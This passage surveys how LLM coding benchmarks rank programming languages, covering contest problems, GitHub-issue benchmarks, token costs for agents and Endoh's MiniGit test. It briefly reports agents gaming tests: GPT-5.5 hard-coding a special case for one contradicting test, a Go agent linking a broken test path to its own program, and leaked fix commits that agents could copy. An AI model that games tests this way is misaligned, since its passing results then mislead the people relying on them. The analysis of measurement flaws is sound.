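| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86.9 | 42.3 | 78.7 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5 | 84.3 | 44.4 | 72.1 | 66.2 |
| o4-mini | 82.3 | 42.3 | 73.8 | 63.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.3 | 40.3 | 65.6 | 56.9 |
| Grok 4 | 76.8 | 41.2 | 59.0 | 60.9 |

For Claude Opus 4, Elixir drops from first place to ninth, behind C#, Racket, TypeScript, Kotlin, Ruby, Julia, Shell and Rust. Rust rises from seventeenth to eighth. For o4-mini, Elixir is still first, but only narrowly, with 45 correct answers out of 61 compared with 45 out of 62 in TypeScript.

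Elixir went from 198 problems in the full set to 61 in Lite. A blog post also called *AutoCodeBench* (2026), subtitled *When LLMs Generate Code Benchmarks*, points out that a problem can be missing from Lite because too few models solved it or because too many did. The published figures show that the reasons differed between languages. Of the 137 Elixir problems left out of Lite, only five were solved by no model, compared with 72 of the 131 Python problems left out. So the full Elixir set contained many problems that most models could solve, while more than a third of the problems in the full Python set went unsolved.

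Models may still be better at Elixir than at Python despite their scores on Lite. Choosing problems by how many models solved them pulls the languages' scores together, whatever the cause of the gap. If models were much better at Elixir, many would solve the typical Elixir problem, and the selection would exclude it. Finding out which explanation is right requires giving the models the same problems in both languages.

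### The same 100 problems in Python, Java, Rust and Elixir

HackerNoon, a technology website, published a test of this kind in 2026. Five models each had to solve 100 LeetCode problems in Python, Java, Rust and Elixir, and LeetCode's own system judged the programs. The problems had appeared between October 2025 and February 2026, after the release of every model except Gemini 3 Flash. Fifteen were easy, 59 medium and 26 hard. The table gives the number of accepted solutions out of 100:

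| Model | Python | Java | Rust | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 93 | 94 | 80 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 84 | 93 | 78 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 82 | 77 | 39 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 73 | 65 | 65 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 50 | 52 | 51 | 35 |

Four of the five models did significantly worse in Elixir than in Python on identical problems, by 15 to 43 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the 43-point gap, but it scored higher in Elixir (64.0%) than in Python (39.3%) on the Tencent benchmark, which gives each language different problems.

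LeetCode may be an unusually hard test for Elixir. Many standard algorithms repeatedly change the elements of an array, and Elixir does not allow a program to change existing data. The usual workarounds are slower, and the HackerNoon test counted a correct program that ran out of time as a failure. LeetCode problems are also short and self-contained, so they do not test Valim's main argument, which is about keeping track of changes in a large program. But the Tencent problems are self-contained too, so that argument cannot explain Elixir's high scores on them.

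The HackerNoon article attributes the results to training data. At the time of the test, GitHub had about 26.5 million public repositories in Python, 20.2 million in Java, 1 million in Rust and 120,000 in Elixir. The scores follow this order only loosely, since Rust did nearly as well as Java in most cases with a twentieth as many repositories. GPT-5 mini's 13-point gap between Python and Rust exceeds the threshold of about 12 points that the article used for all the models, although the article describes all the gaps between these languages as too small to be significant. A threshold based on GPT-5 mini's own scores would be lower, between nine and ten points. Since the table contains fifteen comparisons with Python, one such gap could still be due to chance.

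Gemini 3 Flash is the exception, with 83 in Elixir and 84 in Python. It came out in December 2025, so its training data could have included some of the problems and their solutions, although only 0.05% of the solutions published on LeetCode are in Elixir. The model may instead just write Elixir well.

The same article also compares two dialects of the database language SQL. On 321 database problems, all five models scored 10 to 19 points higher in MySQL than in Oracle SQL, even though the dialects are largely interchangeable. LeetCode has about 15 times as many published solutions in MySQL as in Oracle SQL. Most of these problems were old enough for their solutions to have been in the training data, so the higher scores may reflect memorized answers rather than a better command of MySQL.

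### Real issues from GitHub repositories

Benchmarks in the SWE-bench family use the resolved rate to measure how well an agent can fix a bug in a large existing project, an ability that contest problems barely test. The agent receives the issue description and the repository as it was before the fix.

Early results favoured Python. On Multi-SWE-bench, released in 2025, the agents of the time resolved a far larger share of Python issues than of issues in any other language. HackerNoon reports similar drops on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 issues in languages other than Python.

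More recent agents no longer show this pattern. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, combined the 300 issues of SWE-bench Multilingual with 50 Python issues from a different set, SWE-bench Verified Mini. They were mainly interested in harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, but they also ran eleven models in one harness, OpenClaw, and reported the results by language. These are the resolved rates for five of the models, in percent:

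| Model | Rust | Java | C/C++ | JS/TS | PHP | Ruby | Python | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 93.0 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 79.1 | 74.4 | 70.5 | 78.0 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 76.7 | 68.2 | 82.0 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 79.1 | 79.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 76.7 | 72.7 | 68.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 69.8 | 60.5 | 66.7 | 48.8 | 62.8 | 68.2 | 62.0 | 47.6 |
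| Seed 2.0-mini | 55.8 | 60.5 | 54.8 | 44.2 | 48.8 | 36.4 | 54.0 | 33.3 |

GPT 5.5 resolved 78% of the Python issues (39 of 50) and 78% of the others (234 of 300). Most of the eleven models did best in Rust, which is too strict for language models according to a popular theory.

The samples are small, which weakens the case for recommending Rust on the basis of these percentages. GPT 5.5 resolved 40 of 43 Rust issues, 39 of 50 Python issues and 26 of 42 Go issues. If these were random samples of issues in each language, the model's true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 81% to 98% for Rust, 65% to 87% for Python and 47% to 75% for Go (95% confidence intervals by Wilson's method). The gap between Rust and Python is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 29.

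All eleven models did better on the Rust issues than on the Python issues, and all of them did worst in Go. This agreement makes the ranking look more certain than it is, because every model worked on the same 43 Rust issues. It is good evidence that these issues are easier for agents than the 50 Python ones, but very little evidence about Rust issues in general. Testing a few hundred more issues from other projects would help show whether the ranking holds more widely, but testing more models would not.

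### Why the order of languages changes

The order of four common languages depends heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark and model | Highest to lowest score |
|---|---|
| AutoCodeBench, Claude Opus 4 | Java 55.9, Python 40.3, Rust 38.7, Go 37.2 |
| AutoCodeBench-Lite, Claude Opus 4 | Rust 67.5, Java 64.8, Python 56.9, Go 53.3 |
| Claw-SWE-Bench, GPT 5.5 | Rust 93.0, Java 86.0, Python 78.0, Go 61.9 |

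Rust moves from third place to first between the first two rows, which have the same model and the same source of problems. In *Multi-LCB*, GPT-OSS-120B's scores on identical problems in these four languages were all within about one point of each other. This shows that a capable model can score about equally well in all four, but because the models differ, it does not prove that the gaps in the table come entirely from the choice of problems.

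With real repositories, part of the explanation is that a language's score depends on a handful of projects. Claw-SWE-Bench covers 43 repositories, so the seven language groups other than Python have, on average, at most six projects each. If one of the Go projects is especially difficult, Go looks like a difficult language. Issues from the same project also tend to be similar in the quality of their descriptions, the size of the codebase and how long the tests take. Forty-three issues from six projects therefore provide less information than 43 issues from 43 projects, and the confidence intervals above are, if anything, too narrow.

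The issues also differ in size. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several benchmarks and found that reference fixes change an average of 38 lines in SWE-bench Verified, which contains only Python issues, and 224 in Multi-SWE-bench. The medians are closer, at 25 and 64, so a few very large changes account for much of the difference. Multi-SWE-bench compared Python issues from SWE-bench Verified with issues in other languages that its own team had collected. People had also checked the Python issues for OpenAI before they were added to SWE-bench Verified. Python's large lead in 2025 may therefore have come as much from smaller, cleaner tasks as from the models' knowledge of Python.

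Faulty tests can lower scores in one language more than in another. For the Tencent benchmark, six annotators checked problems in the six original languages and judged 83.5% of the Python problems valid, compared with 93.3% in Shell. The most common fault was an incomplete description, such as one that omitted a function name the tests required, so even a perfect programmer would fail some of these problems. The annotators did not check Elixir or any other translated language, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from broken Python problems. The difficulty filter makes this slightly worse because it always keeps broken problems, which a model can never solve ten times out of ten.

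A mistake in the testing environment can also raise scores in only some languages. Zheng and colleagues found that the containers for SWE-bench Multilingual held the later history of each project, including the commit that fixed the issue. Agents could look up the number of the pull request and copy the solution. The software that built the containers removed this history for Python projects but not for projects in other languages. When Zheng and colleagues deleted it, Claude Opus 4.7's resolved rate on the 300 issues fell by 8 points, Kimi K2.6's by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2. They now delete it in all standard runs. In earlier tests with the same containers, a leak like this could have hidden a real advantage for Python or created an apparent advantage for another language.

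### Large projects and ambiguous labels

Benchmarks with harder tasks have even smaller samples. For LoLBench, Peng and colleagues collected 100 proposals for new features in 29 large software systems, including Kubernetes, Apache Kafka and the standard versions of Python and Java. The proposals average about 5,000 words, and the human developers who implemented them changed around 5,500 lines for each. The best agents, which used Claude Opus 5, resolved 14 of the 100 tasks.

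LoLBench has 36 tasks in Java, 25 in Python, 18 in Go, 8 in Rust and 13 in four other languages. An agent with a resolved rate of 14% would complete about one of the eight Rust tasks on average. Completing a second would double its Rust score from 12.5% to 25%. Even an agent that failed all eight could have a true success rate of up to 32%. LoLBench is useful for testing what agents can do in large systems, but it is not suitable for ranking languages.

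The language of some tasks is unclear. Peng and colleagues assign one language to each project, and 18 of the 25 Python tasks come from CPython, the standard program for running Python code. Much of CPython is written in C. One proposal they describe replaces the component that analyses the grammar of Python programs, and an agent implementing it may have to write a good deal of C. Similarly, 14 of the 36 Java tasks come from OpenJDK, which contains a lot of C++. OpenJDK also has 7.7 million lines of code, while Prometheus, a Go project in the same benchmark, has about 250,000. A difference between the Java and Go scores could therefore be due to the size of the projects, the kind of software or the language.

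Much of the difficulty in these tasks has little to do with writing code in a particular language. Peng and colleagues attribute the largest share of failures to agents missing some of the code that needed changes. When they gave three agents a list of files and a description of the interfaces from the real solution, the agents' resolved rates rose by 16 to 22 points. How hard the right files are to find depends on how a project is organised and how much its proposal reveals.

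### Comparisons that remain valid

Statistical adjustment cannot make a comparison between languages fair when each problem occurs in only one language. Wu and colleagues used a separate baseline for each problem, which requires results for the same problem in several languages. Adjusting for measurable features, such as the number of lines in the fix, would help a little, but two ten-line fixes can differ greatly in difficulty.

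These benchmarks are much better for comparing models within one language than for comparing languages, because models tested in the same language get the same problems. In the Tencent benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were almost level in Python (40.3% and 38.8%) and Java (53.2% and 52.7%), but in Rust, Gemini solved 49 of the 199 problems and DeepSeek-R1 solved 74. OpenAI's o3 scored 22.0% in Go, about half of GPT-5's 45.0%, although its average across all languages was only 2.4 points lower. A low score may still have a trivial cause, such as a recurring formatting mistake, but the difficulty of the problems cannot explain these gaps. For a team that has already chosen Rust, the models' Rust scores are more useful than their averages.

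The harness also affects the resolved rate. Zheng and colleagues ran Qwen 3.6-flash in seven harnesses on the same 350 issues, and its resolved rate ranged from 38.5% to 62.8%. That 24-point spread is larger than the gap between Rust and Python for any of the eleven models they tested.

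## Coding agents working with a compiler and tests

Rust scored lower than Python in *PROBE* entirely because of compilation failures. A coding agent can repair these failures, so it should fail fewer problems because of them, but every round of repair uses tokens.

### The same 100 problems in four languages

Wu and colleagues measured both effects in July 2026. They drew 100 problems at random from the 499 in LiveCodeBench that already use plain text for input and output. Five models worked on all 100 problems in each of Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for a total of 2,000 sessions. Three of the models have open weights (Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and GLM-5.2), and two are commercial (GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

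Every model used the same simple harness, mini-swe-agent, which lets the model issue shell commands. For each problem, the agent had a folder with all the test inputs and expected outputs (a median of 22 tests) and a script that ran the program on them. Its prompt included instructions to run this script and submit as soon as every test passed. A session ended when the agent submitted, or after 40 turns or ten minutes.

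The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100, with the median number of output tokens per session in brackets. A problem counts as solved if any version of the program passed every test, even if the agent later broke it or never submitted it.

| Model | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 84 (11,099) | 82 (11,552) | 86 (15,014) | 62 (23,097) |
| Qwen 3.6 | 84 (2,830) | 79 (3,357) | 84 (4,045) | 77 (8,546) |
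| GLM-5.2 | 100 (861) | 97 (902) | 97 (1,679) | 99 (1,587) |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 (643) | 99 (890) | 98 (834) | 97 (965) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 (1,348) | 96 (1,407) | 96 (1,324) | 95 (1,865) |

Apart from Gemma's poor result in OCaml, no model's score varies by more than seven problems between languages. Token counts vary much more. Qwen's median session in OCaml used three times as many tokens as its median session in Python.

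An informal test in February 2026 covered more languages and had a similar result for strong models. Ten models worked as agents on ten puzzles from Advent of Code 2025, an annual series of programming puzzles, in each of 12 languages. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all 120 combinations on the first try. The weaker models had more trouble outside the common languages. All ten models had perfect scores in Python and Ruby, but only seven did in Java, Rust and Haskell, and only four in OCaml, Elixir, Elm and ReScript, a small language that compiles to JavaScript. Each model made only one run. The puzzles came from the first five days of the series and were too easy to show differences between languages for the best models.

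Some of the problems with rare languages were easy to fix. In ReScript, only one of the ten models finished all the puzzles without help, even with retries. Two did when they were warned about number overflow and given more time, and seven did when the prompt included a 150-line guide to the language.

### Separating the cost of the language from the cost of the problem

To give each problem its own baseline, Wu and colleagues fitted a type of statistical model called a mixed-effects model, separately for each language model:

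log T(p, L) = m + u(p) + b(L) + e(p, L)

T(p, L) is the number of output tokens for problem p in language L, and m is the average level. u(p) is higher for problems that take more tokens, b(L) is the effect of the language, set to zero for Python, and e(p, L) is whatever remains. Adding logarithms multiplies the original numbers, so each language multiplies a problem's token count by a fixed factor relative to Python, exp(b(L)), which is 1.69 for Qwen in OCaml. If an easy problem takes 1,000 tokens in Python and a hard one takes 20,000, the model predicts 1,690 and 33,800 in OCaml.

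These are the factors relative to Python, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.85 (0.70–1.04) | 1.07 (0.88–1.31) | 1.44 (1.18–1.75) |
| Qwen 3.6 | 1.21 (1.03–1.42) | 1.20 (1.02–1.41) | 1.69 (1.44–1.98) |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 (1.09–1.65) | 1.57 (1.28–1.93) | 1.54 (1.25–1.88) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 (1.18–1.43) | 1.36 (1.24–1.49) | 1.30 (1.19–1.43) |
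| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 (1.08–1.28) | 1.16 (1.07–1.26) | 1.28 (1.18–1.39) |

OCaml cost 28% to 69% more. Java and Rust made no significant difference to the cost for Gemma, but cost 16% to 57% more for the other four models.

A lack of training data cannot be the whole explanation, because public code is about as plentiful in Java as in Python. GPT-5.5's factors are almost the same for all three languages, so OCaml's rarity does not seem to increase this model's token use further. Longer programs may explain part of its increase over Python, since its typical Python session took only 643 tokens in total. Familiarity with the problems could also contribute. They had been public for more than a year, and a model trained on a Python solution will probably need less reasoning to write it in Python again.

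The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from the problem, was lowest for GLM (0.73) and highest for Claude Sonnet (0.97). It is the variance of u(p) divided by the combined variance of u(p) and e(p, L). At 0.97, a problem that is expensive in Python is almost certain to be expensive in Rust as well. The remaining 3% comes from chance and from how well particular problems suit particular languages. It excludes the overall effect of language, which the model captures separately in b(L).

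The factors probably understate how many tokens it takes to finish a program in OCaml, at least for the two smaller models, because the calculation includes sessions that ran out of time or turns and counts only the tokens they had used by then. In OCaml, 51 of Gemma's 100 sessions ended this way, compared with 18 in Python. For Qwen, the numbers were 29 and 18.

A team paying for many sessions also needs to know total token use, which depends heavily on a few very long sessions. Dividing all output tokens by the number of solved problems ranks the languages differently from the table. Claude Sonnet used 6,099 tokens per solved problem in Python, 5,648 in OCaml and 4,534 in Rust. Python therefore took the most tokens overall, although it took the fewest on a typical problem. Gemma used 31,768 in Python and 45,390 in OCaml. With only 100 problems, a few very long sessions can change these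 totals.

Output tokens are also only part of a session's token use. Gemma's median OCaml session produced about twice as many output tokens as its median Python session but processed almost nine times as many input tokens (84,781 compared with 9,558), because the agent took more turns.

### Stuck on compile errors

To find out where the extra tokens went, Wu and colleagues recovered every version of each program that an agent had saved and ran the full set of tests on it, whether or not the agent had done so. In the sessions that Qwen solved, these were the medians up to the first correct version:

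| Language | Turns | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 1,756 |
| Java | 1 | 2,153 |
| Rust | 3 | 2,409 |
| OCaml | 6 | 3,330 |

GPT-5.5 needed two or three turns in every language. Its first version in Python was correct for 90 of the 100 problems, while 27 of its first versions in OCaml failed and needed repair.

Gemma in OCaml is the clearest case of a model struggling with a language. Of its failed versions, 92% did not compile and 8% gave wrong answers, so it rarely found out whether its algorithm worked. On one problem, it rewrote its program 14 times without passing any more tests. In the last seven rewrites, it alternated between exact copies of two earlier attempts. Once it identified the type error, the program compiled and passed every test with its original algorithm.

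Such loops were common. On 71% of the OCaml problems and 15% of the Python problems, Gemma rewrote its code at least twice in a row without changing the test results. Qwen did so on 60% and 8%, respectively.

Some of the extra work in OCaml comes from its tools rather than the language. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, sorted each stretch of work between successive versions into 12 kinds, and the researchers reviewed its labels. In OCaml, 12% of Qwen's stretches went to problems with things like file names, build settings or the test script's output, compared with none in Python. GPT-5.5, which had little trouble with OCaml itself, still spent 10% of its stretches on such problems. A team that works in OCaml every day could avoid many of them by giving the agent a few lines of instructions about the team's build system.

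### What a compiler adds, and what it leaves wrong

Because every agent in these sessions had a compiler, the results do not show how much the compiler contributed. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) compared models with and without one. They asked 16 models, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, to solve 699 tasks in C. The tasks came from Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to the same tasks in many languages. A model without the compiler had one attempt, while a model with it received any error message along with its faulty program and could try again, up to five attempts in all.

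With access to a compiler, every model produced a larger share of programs that compiled, with increases of 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. The share rose from 92.0% to 99.9% for Llama 3.3, the largest model, and from 18.0% to 97.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, which then outperformed every model without a compiler. Kjellberg and colleagues conclude that a small model with a compiler can replace a much larger one.

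The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. Qwen's first answers shared almost no text with its second ones, and most of the answers that least resembled the reference solutions contained no code. The error message may therefore have helped mainly by prompting the model to produce a program. The models without a compiler also had no second attempt, so some of the improvement may come from trying again.

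More importantly, Kjellberg and colleagues did not run tests. They compared the programs with reference solutions using measures of similarity, which cannot establish whether a program works, and checked three tasks by hand. Across the 16 models and three tasks, the 48 programs divided as follows:

| | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without compiler | 12 | 10 | 26 |
| With compiler | 16 | 18 | 14 |

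The number of incorrect programs fell by 12, but the number of fully correct ones rose by only four. Using the compiler turned many obvious failures into programs that run and do part of the job.

Models may not always need the compiler's explanation of an error to fix it. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) compared kinds of feedback on programs with deliberately inserted faults. For Java programs with compile errors, the compiler's messages led to the highest repair rate, but not one significantly higher than simple feedback did. The models could apparently find some of these faults from the code alone. For Python programs, test results were the most useful feedback.

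An agent also has to run the compiler to benefit from it. *Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-weight models working on existing projects in C, C++ and TypeScript. Between 24% and 37% of the attempts that produced a final patch introduced a compile error along the way. Depending on the model, 30% to 74% of those attempts still had a compile error at the end. In 17% to 38% of the attempts that ended with an error, the agent had never compiled the affected file after breaking it.

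### Rewriting programs that already pass

Agents can ignore tests in the same way. Wu and colleagues recorded 44 sessions in which Gemma wrote a correct program but no test run showed every test passing. In 43 of them, Gemma never ran the test script, despite instructions to do so. It usually had a correct program after its first turn and then kept working on it for several more turns.

Instead of using the script, Gemma and Qwen often worked through the sample inputs in their reasoning or made up their own test cases. On one Python problem, Gemma had a correct program by its second turn. It then wrote that the logic was "not quite right", rewrote the program, added comments and changed the recursion limit, although the program used no recursion. The session timed out before Gemma submitted anything. On another problem, it rewrote a correct program in case it was too slow, and the faster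 version failed every test. Gemma fixed that version, broke it again and submitted the broken one.

This kind of waste puts Python at a disadvantage. On about a third of the problems in Python and Rust, Gemma repeatedly changed a program that already passed. It did so on only 12% in OCaml, where it had fewer working programs to polish. Over half of the Python changes were cosmetic or meant to improve speed. In all four languages, in sessions where Gemma solved the problem, it typically used more tokens after its first correct program than before it.

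GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet mostly wrote the program, ran the tests and submitted. After the first correct version, GPT-5.5 typically used around 40 more tokens and Claude Sonnet 100 to 140. For a weaker model, a harness that runs the tests automatically after every change and stops when they pass could save more tokens than switching languages would.

### Working in Python first

Some of the tokens in an OCaml or Rust session are Python. On one problem, Qwen spent 12 turns writing and testing a Python solution before translating it into OCaml. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust problems and 18% of the Java problems, sometimes for a quick calculation and sometimes for a complete prototype. On a hard OCaml problem, Claude Sonnet explored the mathematics in Python for 23 turns, and its first OCaml program then passed all 42 tests. Working in Python first lets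 a model find the algorithm before it has to express it in a less familiar language.

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents 80 simple tasks, such as sorting numbers, in languages that hobbyists designed to be strange. One of these languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark. The agents could run their programs freely but had to pass hidden tests.

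The two best agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, solved 64 and 79 of the tasks in Brainfuck, often by writing a Python program that printed the Brainfuck program. On one task, Opus wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed, and then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, the scores fell to 27 and 29. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, so the agents needed a familiar language but not Python in particular.

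Telling weaker agents about the strategy of writing a generator did not help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the Brainfuck tasks both before and after reading a description of how to write one. When given a small Python library for building a generator, it solved 64. This suggests that companies with in-house languages would help agents more with working tools than with written advice, though those languages are less awkward than Brainfuck.

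Models also tend to choose Python when nobody has specified a language. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models tasks from six benchmarks without naming a language. The models used Python for 90% to 97% of the tasks, depending on the model. The researchers also described five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice because speed or control of memory matters, such as a trading platform with very short delays, and asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each project. No model used Rust for any of these projects, while Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%) and JavaScript in eight.

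Across all models and projects, the language a model recommended first was the one it used most often in only seven of 40 cases. For a web server handling many simultaneous requests, GPT-4o-mini recommended Go and Rust ahead of all other languages, but when it wrote the code, it used JavaScript in 73% of its answers, Python in 28%, Go in 2% and Rust in none. It therefore makes sense for developers to name the language they want in the prompt, and they can reasonably ask the model for a recommendation first.

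Twist and colleagues tested models released between 2022 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. It is also debatable whether Python was a poor choice, since a request for initial code could mean a quick prototype. Python was the cheapest language on typical problems for most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested, and many people can read it. But the gap between the languages that the models in Twist and colleagues' study recommended and the ones they used shows that they did not choose Python for these reasons.

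### Small problems and visible tests

One objection to the token comparison is that its problems are tiny. GPT-5.5 typically needed fewer than 1,000 tokens, so a few lines of standard code at the top of a Java program can noticeably raise the count. In a program of several thousand lines, they would hardly matter. But other work, such as finding out which parts a change affects, could take more tokens as the program grows. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large projects, though they expect agents to waste more effort there.

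A second objection is that an agent can pass the visible tests with a program that fails on other inputs. Adding a few more visible tests doesn't solve this. Wu and colleagues, who chose visible tests to match everyday practice, checked for cheating by having a language model flag suspicious programs and then reviewing those by hand. They found two cases, both from GPT-5.5 on the same problem. The model had worked out a nearly correct rule and added a special case for the one test that contradicted it.

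Deliberate cheating was therefore rare, but the check provides little evidence about how often programs written without cheating fail on untested inputs. The accuracy figures show how often agents can pass a known set of tests, which is easier than writing a correct program. If these hidden faults are more common in one language than another, the nearly equal scores would not reveal it. Withholding half of each problem's tests from the agents and using them for scoring would have been an easy way to find out.

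## Building whole programs in many languages

### A small version of Git in 13 languages

Most of the agents that Wu and colleagues tested used more tokens in Java, Rust and OCaml than in Python, but the contest problems needed only short programs. Yusuke Endoh, in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, tried a somewhat larger task in March 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to build a simplified version of Git, the tool most programmers use to record successive versions of their files. In the first stage, the agent started from an empty folder and wrote commands for creating a repository, adding files, saving a version and listing saved versions. In the second, it added four more commands, such as one that shows what has changed. Endoh told the agent to read a specification and make sure that a test script passed.

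Endoh used Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort and covered 13 languages. Two extra set-ups required the agent to satisfy a type checker as well: mypy for Python, and Steep for Ruby. With 20 runs of each stage in each of the 15 set-ups, there were 600 runs. The specification used a simple custom hash function, so that no language could gain an advantage from a ready-made library. These are the averages for both stages together:

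| Language | Typing | Cost | Seconds | Seconds in stage two | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | dynamic | $0.36 | 73 | 40 | 219 |
| Python | dynamic | $0.38 | 75 | 42 | 235 |
| JavaScript | dynamic | $0.39 | 81 | 45 | 248 |
| Go | static | $0.50 | 102 | 54 | 324 |
| Java | static | $0.50 | 115 | 51 | 303 |
| Rust | static | $0.54 | 114 | 60 | 303 |
| Perl | dynamic | $0.55 | 130 | 46 | 315 |
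| Python with mypy | checked | $0.57 | 125 | 73 | 326 |
| OCaml | static | $0.58 | 128 | 47 | 216 |
| Lua | dynamic | $0.58 | 144 | 47 | 398 |
| Scheme | dynamic | $0.60 | 131 | 64 | 310 |
| TypeScript | static | $0.62 | 133 | 63 | 310 |
| C | static | $0.74 | 156 | 91 | 517 |
| Haskell | static | $0.74 | 174 | 100 | 224 |
| Ruby with Steep | checked | $0.84 | 187 | 82 | 304 |

According to Endoh, the languages with static typing needed 1.4 to 2.6 times as much time and money. The upper figure is the time Ruby with Steep took relative to plain Ruby. The languages with built-in static typing cost 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as Ruby and took 1.4 to 2.4 times as long.

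Three very popular scripting languages were cheaper than all the others in the table, but the costs don't really divide by typing. Perl, Lua and Scheme are dynamically typed, and their average cost of $0.58 was close to the $0.60 average for the seven statically typed languages.

Part of their lead came from starting in an empty folder, because a new Rust or TypeScript project needs configuration files, while a Ruby program can be a single file. In the second stage, when the project already existed, Java was only nine seconds behind Python. But configuration can't be the whole explanation, because Perl and Lua scripts don't need it either, and their first stages took 84 and 96 seconds, compared with 33 for Python. OCaml and Haskell programs were about as short as the Ruby ones but cost 1.6 and 2.1 times as much. Endoh suspects that the model spent more tokens on reasoning in those languages.

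The two type checkers allow a cleaner comparison because the language stays the same. Adding mypy raised the cost of the Python version by 50%, and adding Steep raised the cost of the Ruby version by 133%. With Steep, the average number of exchanges between the model and its tools in the first stage rose from 6 to 20. But plain Python and plain Ruby had already passed in all their runs, so the experiment could not show a benefit from type checking.

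Endoh is one of Ruby's developers and warns readers about that bias. Anthropic had also given Endoh six months of free access to Claude. InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* collects objections to the benchmark, including that very few useful prototypes are as small as 200 lines. Endoh agrees that static typing may help in larger programs and would like someone to test this.

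Several readers asked about Elixir, one of them because it ranked first in Tencent's benchmark. Endoh replied with the results of two trial runs, in which Elixir cost $0.71 and $1.20 and Ruby cost $0.38 both times. Two runs are too few for a ranking, but they don't support the idea that Elixir suits models especially well.

### A test that ran the wrong program

Only three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Endoh said this might be a coincidence but noted that both languages have static typing and unusual concepts. In one of the Rust logs, the agent said the tests were wrong. Endoh thought this was a hallucination, because all the other Rust trials had succeeded.

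The agent was probably right. Another programmer re-examined the benchmark later in 2026 and found that one test looked for the agent's program one folder too high, at `../../minigit` instead of `../minigit`. No file existed there, so the test failed however good the program was. The first Go agent got around this by creating a link at that path to its own program. Nobody removed the link, so in every later run, in every language, that test checked the first Go agent's program instead of the new one.

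Rust's failures came from runs made before the link existed. When the second programmer rescored the Rust programs on their own code, all of them passed. The only remaining failure is in Haskell, and one failure is far too little evidence to support a theory about difficult languages.

The same re-examination found other weaknesses. Two tests passed whatever value they found, because whoever wrote them had put "pass" in both branches of the check. The agents could read all the tests, with none held out. Many of the programs left out large parts of the specification and still passed.

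These faults make the near-perfect pass rates almost worthless as evidence that the programs were correct. They affect the cost and time figures less, since a wrong path in one test out of many wouldn't make Haskell cost twice as much as Ruby, but it could still have distorted individual averages. The first stage in Go took 47.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 34.5. Nineteen runs of 40 seconds and one of 194 seconds would give almost exactly those numbers, and the first Go agent did have a broken test to investigate, so one slow run may have raised the average. This is a guess that the published times for each run could confirm or refute.

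A more serious problem is that the agents did not all build the same thing. If they skipped more of the specification in Ruby than in Java, for example, Ruby would look cheaper because the agents had built less. The reported figures are best read as the cost of passing a limited test script.

### Short programs and token counts

Another popular argument for dynamic languages is that their finished programs contain fewer tokens. *Which programming languages are most token efficient*, by Martin Alderson, compares solutions to the same Rosetta Code tasks in 19 languages, using a version of GPT-4's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. C needed 2.6 times as many tokens as Clojure, a functional language that runs on the Java platform. Dynamic languages generally needed few tokens, but Haskell and F#, which are statically typed, came close behind because their compilers can work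 out most types without annotations.

Alderson later added J, a terse language for calculations on tables of numbers. J programs averaged 70 tokens, compared with 109 for Clojure. Programs in APL, an older language related to J, averaged 110 because the tokenizer breaks many of APL's special symbols into several tokens each.

People wrote these programs, so the token counts cover only the finished code and leave out the rest of an agent's work. If an agent uses 10,000 tokens on reading, reasoning and testing, a 109-token program brings the total to 10,109. A program 2.6 times as long brings it to 10,283, which is less than 2% more. In larger projects, code takes up more of the agent's context, and *Which programming languages are most token efficient* assumes a share of 80%. But standard lines make up so much of a 100-token program that it is a poor guide to those projects. The author acknowledges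 such limits and calls the comparison an interesting look, not a scientific study.

### A decompressor written from its specification

The programmer who found the faults in the Git benchmark also ran two larger experiments using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. In one, agents wrote a decoder for Zstandard, or zstd, a widely used file compression format. They received the official specification and its list of corrections, but had no internet access and did not see the tests. Most of the tests covered cases that a careful reader could derive from the specification.

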